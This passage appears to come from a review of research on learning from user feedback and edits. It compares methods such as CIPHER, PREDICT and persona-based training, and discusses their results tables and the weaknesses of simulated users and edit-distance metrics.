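But suppose the baker asks for a cheerful announcement of a new loaf, reads it, and decides she would rather sound dignified. The model wrote what she had asked for, but the training treats her change of mind as the model's mistake, so the model will learn to use fewer exclamation marks when somebody asks for "cheerful".

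A request meant to apply only once causes a similar problem. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks the model to rewrite an email in a formal, professional tone, and the signal penalizes words such as "Hey" and "Quick". The researchers expect the model to write more formally when it helps this user with future work emails. The user may prefer a formal tone with all colleagues, or may have wanted it only for this email, perhaps because it was going to a new client.

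Kleine Buening and colleagues tested what happens when a preference changes permanently. They trained a model on replies from a simulated user who consistently preferred, for example, short and casual answers, then reversed the preference after 250 exchanges. The model soon adapted, which shows that it can unlearn an old preference. But the simulated user held each preference for hundreds of exchanges. Someone who wants one formal email and then goes back to casual ones would train the model toward formal writing and then back toward casual writing.

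If the next message has nothing to do with the answer, the signals are close to zero, at least in the examples the researchers show. The method has no comparable protection against people who push a model to break its rules, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't tell harmless feedback from hostile feedback.

### Separate updates for requirements and refinements

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li and colleagues try to limit how far each correction spreads. After sorting the points in each follow-up message into their three kinds, they treat each kind differently:

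- *Requirements for every valid answer* change the model's default behaviour. The researchers use self-distillation, but show the teacher only the requirements and leave out the rest of the message. They also penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour.
- *Optional refinements* train a second component, which reads the request and the model's first answer. It either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change, and the model then revises the answer once.
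- *Points that give the model nothing reliable to aim for* cause no update.

If a user asks for an explanation of photosynthesis and then for a kitchen analogy, the model doesn't start adding kitchen analogies to every explanation. The second component has to learn to recognize which requests call for an analogy and whether the answer already has one.

The researchers compared this with simpler versions, using Ministral 3, a model with 14 billion parameters. They trained the model on feedback from a simulated user for the first test, MemoryBench, and on real follow-up messages from WildChat for the other two.

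| Version | MemoryBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 53.2 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| Requirements and refinements both change the default | 51.1 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Requirements only | 51.4 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Second component never learns to leave answers alone | 50.9 | 57.6 | 64.1 |

Separating the two kinds raised scores by about two points on each test. Self-distillation on whole messages scored 48.7 on MemoryBench, slightly below the untrained model's 49.8.

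The full method also includes a second pass over its answer, which could explain the gain by itself. But a version that kept the second pass and sorted the points without the original request scored only 50.7 on MemoryBench, so the sorting seems to matter. The table's last row also shows that a component that always finds something to refine can make answers significantly worse, especially when the user has given exact instructions.

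This method assumes that model errors and other universal requirements can be recognised from the request. A later wish that contradicts the request should cause no update, so a complete change of mind does no harm. A wish that adds to the request counts as a refinement, whether the person forgot to mention it or thought of it later. The second component also has no information about who is asking, so it can't distinguish vegan cooks from others.

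### Adding a description of the person

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) tell the model about the user so that it doesn't learn to apply one person's preferences to everybody. A language model reads a person's past conversations and writes a short description, called a *persona*, of what they seem to like. When the person objects to an answer, the model rewrites it using the objection. The researchers then train the model to prefer the rewrite to the original for someone with that persona. If the persona describes a vegan, for example, the model can learn to give vegan recipes to vegans without giving them to everybody.

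Researchers trained a small Llama model on conversations from 1,268 WildChat users and had an LLM judge compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. When the trained and untrained models both received personas as they answered, the trained model won 54.9% of its comparisons and the untrained model 31.3%. A version trained on answers rewritten from scratch, without the users' objections, won 47.3%, so about two-thirds of the gain didn't depend on what users had objected to. The objections mattered more for how well answers suited the particular user, where they added 7.9 points.

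Filtering made an even bigger difference. The researchers dropped any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original answer, and applied a second quality filter. The model gained 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 without it. A filter like this removes harmful or confused feedback, but it may also remove good corrections that the reward model can't recognise. That risk is serious, because an LLM judge often missed real fixes in the dispute over noisy feedback.

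The method assumes that people's preferences carry over from one conversation to the next. In a sample of 5,000 users, the personas described 84.5% as preferring serious, formal answers and only 4.9% as preferring casual ones. Many of those people may have been using ChatGPT for work. Someone who spends a month on job applications will seem to prefer formal prose, and may then get a stiff answer when they ask for a birthday poem. Jin and colleagues noticed that some users wanted different things in different areas, such as step-by-step reasoning in maths and quick takeaways in everyday advice. A persona can record this if the person's history includes both areas.

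### Inferring a preference from edits

An edit shows the wording a person settled on, which a complaint usually doesn't. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, set up a test called PRELUDE, in which a writing assistant has to learn from a user's edits over 200 documents. Their own method, CIPHER, leaves the model unchanged and keeps written notes about the user instead:

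1. The user supplies a document to summarise, or notes to turn into an email.
2. CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents, for example the top five, and retrieves the note stored with each one.
3. A language model merges these notes into one description, such as "bullet points, brief", and writes the text accordingly.
4. The user edits the text.
5. If the edit is very small, CIPHER stores the description it used. Otherwise, the language model writes a new note to explain the edit, and CIPHER stores that.

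The user can read the notes and correct them, which isn't possible when a preference is buried in a model's weights.

The assistant's penalty is the total *edit distance* across all documents. For each document, this is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the draft into the user's version. If the baker changes "We open at eight" to "We open at seven", the distance is about 1. If she adds "Do pop in and say hello", it is about 6. The first edit prevents customers from arriving at the wrong time, but it counts for much less than the second.

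GPT-4 played the user. The researchers gave it a hidden preference for each type of document, such as playful storytelling for news articles and bullet points for Wikipedia pages. GPT-4 first decided whether a draft satisfied the preference, and edited it only if it didn't. These are the total edit distances:

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents | 57,915 | 26,852 |
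| Similar past edits shown as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference, supplied by the researchers | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER closed 37% of the gap between no learning and full knowledge of the user's preferences for summaries, and 72% for emails. The second row shows what can happen when a program applies a preference about one kind of document to every kind. When the assistant used a single description of the user's preferences for everything, the user had to edit the summaries 20% more than if it had learned nothing.

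CIPHER assumes that edits express stable, unstated preferences that depend on the type of document. If the person's taste changes, the old notes stay in the store. CIPHER retrieves notes by how similar the documents are, not by how recent they are, so it may try to merge an old note that says "formal" with a newer one that says "casual". If the person corrects a date the model got wrong, CIPHER still treats the edit as evidence of a preference.

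### Problems with the test

*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) criticises the preferences that Gao and colleagues gave their simulated user. Some hardly affect the text, either because it is unclear what they require ("skillful foreshadowing") or because models already write that way ("clear"). Four of the five types of summary are meant to be short, brief or concise. One preference has six parts, while others have only three.

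They also object to scoring by edit distance, which can vary a lot between drafts written to fit the same preferences and correlated only weakly with how well the assistant had identified the user's preferences. Once the simulated user accepts a draft, the edit distance is zero, so the assistant gains nothing by learning more. Editing also draws the user towards the assistant's wording. In their own version of the test, the user and the assistant therefore write separate texts, and the assistant learns by comparing them.

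The PREDICT method splits each inferred preference into parts, such as "use emojis" and "use conditional expressions". It writes a trial text, compares it with the user's, and revises its list of preferences up to three times. It then checks each part against the user's other texts and drops any that they don't support.

In these results, 0 is the score for an assistant that knows nothing about the user and 100 is the score for one that has the true preferences:

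| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | 29 | 35 |
| CIPHER's approach with PREDICT's prompts | 59 | 68 |
| PREDICT | 72 | 75 |
| Past texts shown as examples | 81 | 75 |
| PREDICT and examples together | 89 | 93 |

About three-quarters of PREDICT's advantage over CIPHER came from better-written prompts. Showing the model the user's past texts, without describing the preference, worked as well as PREDICT for emails and better for summaries. Examples worked best for conveying a format, such as a screenplay, while descriptions worked better for tone.

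The check against other texts is a sensible protection against one-off wishes, which should fail it. It added only 2 to 5 points in the writing tasks, but those tasks couldn't measure its full value because GPT-4o played users whose preferences never changed. The check could therefore only remove the language model's own wrong guesses. It could also make the assistant slower to adapt when a real user's taste changes, since the older texts will contradict the new preference.

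### Three ways to train on one edit

Some of the researchers behind PRELUDE later used edits to fine-tune the model itself. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that an edit can provide a text to imitate, a sign that the edited version is better than the draft, or a penalty that rises with the size of the edit.

The same edit can teach a model different lessons, depending on how it is used in training. Suppose the baker receives a dull announcement, deletes two sentences, and sends the rest because customers are waiting. A model trained to imitate her version learns to write short, dull announcements. A model trained on the comparison learns only that the shorter version is better, which is true. A model trained on how much she changed may learn to treat the draft as nearly right.

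Misra and colleagues trained a model in each way and used a program to choose between them based on how much each new user edited. The combination was the most reliable, though the users were again simulated. Their mathematical analysis also assumes that people have some chance of turning any draft they receive into the best possible answer. That assumption fails when a draft leaves something out and the person only deletes sentences.

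### How real people edit

Many people do seem to edit that way. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with GPT-4o as the user and then with people. They asked each participant to revise ten summaries for an assigned audience, either children watching television or busy managers.

With the simulated user, a single example was enough for two methods of learning from edits to beat an assistant that didn't learn. With people, the method that showed the assistant past edits brought no significant improvement across the ten summaries. The method that kept written notes did bring an improvement, but only eight people used it, and they all seem to have deleted sentences with little or no rewording. The researchers don't trust that result and conclude that neither method was worth using.

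The notes could also be too vague. One read "the user shortened the summary significantly", which was correct but left out how long the summary had been or should be, and later summaries got no shorter. GPT-4o had been an easier user to learn from than people were, because its edits were more extreme and more consistent. Its versions for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's.

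The study also tested whether edit distance measures dissatisfaction. Participants rated each summary's suitability before they edited it. The correlation between rating and edit distance was −0.32, so the size of an edit accounted for only about 10% of the variation in ratings.

The final sample was only 30 of the 76 people recruited. Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. They took this as a sign of carelessness, but some of those people may have thought the summary was fine. Their conclusions were much the same with looser exclusion rules. Participants were also writing for an assigned audience, and might have taken more care with their own work.

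When participants in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) tried to make a text their own, some mostly changed the model's text, while others added new passages in their own style. Participants replaced "cozy" with "comfortable" and "assistance" with "help". A preference for plainer words would explain the second change but not obviously the first. Sometimes a person just prefers one word to another, and a general description of their style won't predict that.

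### Edits based on facts the model never had

Doctors edit AI drafts carefully because they have to sign them, but their edits can be flawed training data because they often add information the model didn't have. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters for which an AI tool had drafted the notes. It estimates that over 45% of the edited notes contain something the doctor added that the model's inputs don't support. The doctor may, for example, have seen a new lab result or spoken to the patient in the corridor.

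None of the methods above covers this kind of edit. The model made no error with the information it had, and the doctor isn't expressing a preference. If developers train the model to produce the edited note from the original inputs, they reward it for stating a lab result that wasn't in those inputs, which can teach it to make up plausible results.

The real notes are confidential, so Jeong and colleagues tested this on a public collection of hospital records. They had GPT-5.5 edit AI-written summaries of hospital stays to match what clinicians had written, and trained three small models on the edited versions. One of them, a Qwen model, used more of the medical terms that appear in clinicians' summaries (its score for this rose from 0.25 to 0.38), but its score for factual accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. A developer who only compared its summaries with the clinicians' would have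 thought the training had worked.

The researchers then had a language model find and undo the unsupported edits before training. Nurse practitioners compared summaries of ten hospital stays. In eight of them, the untrained models' summaries were better supported by the records than those from models trained on the raw edits. Once the unsupported edits were removed, the trained models' summaries were at least as well supported as the untrained models' in nine.

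Jeong and colleagues also tried removing edits that reflected one clinician's habits, which was much harder. The language model agreed with the nurse practitioners on whether an edit was personal in only 13 of 25 cases, and the nurse practitioners were unanimous in only 16. If a doctor turns a paragraph into bullet points, the edited note looks the same whether the change reflects a personal habit, a rule at that hospital, or something any reader would welcome.
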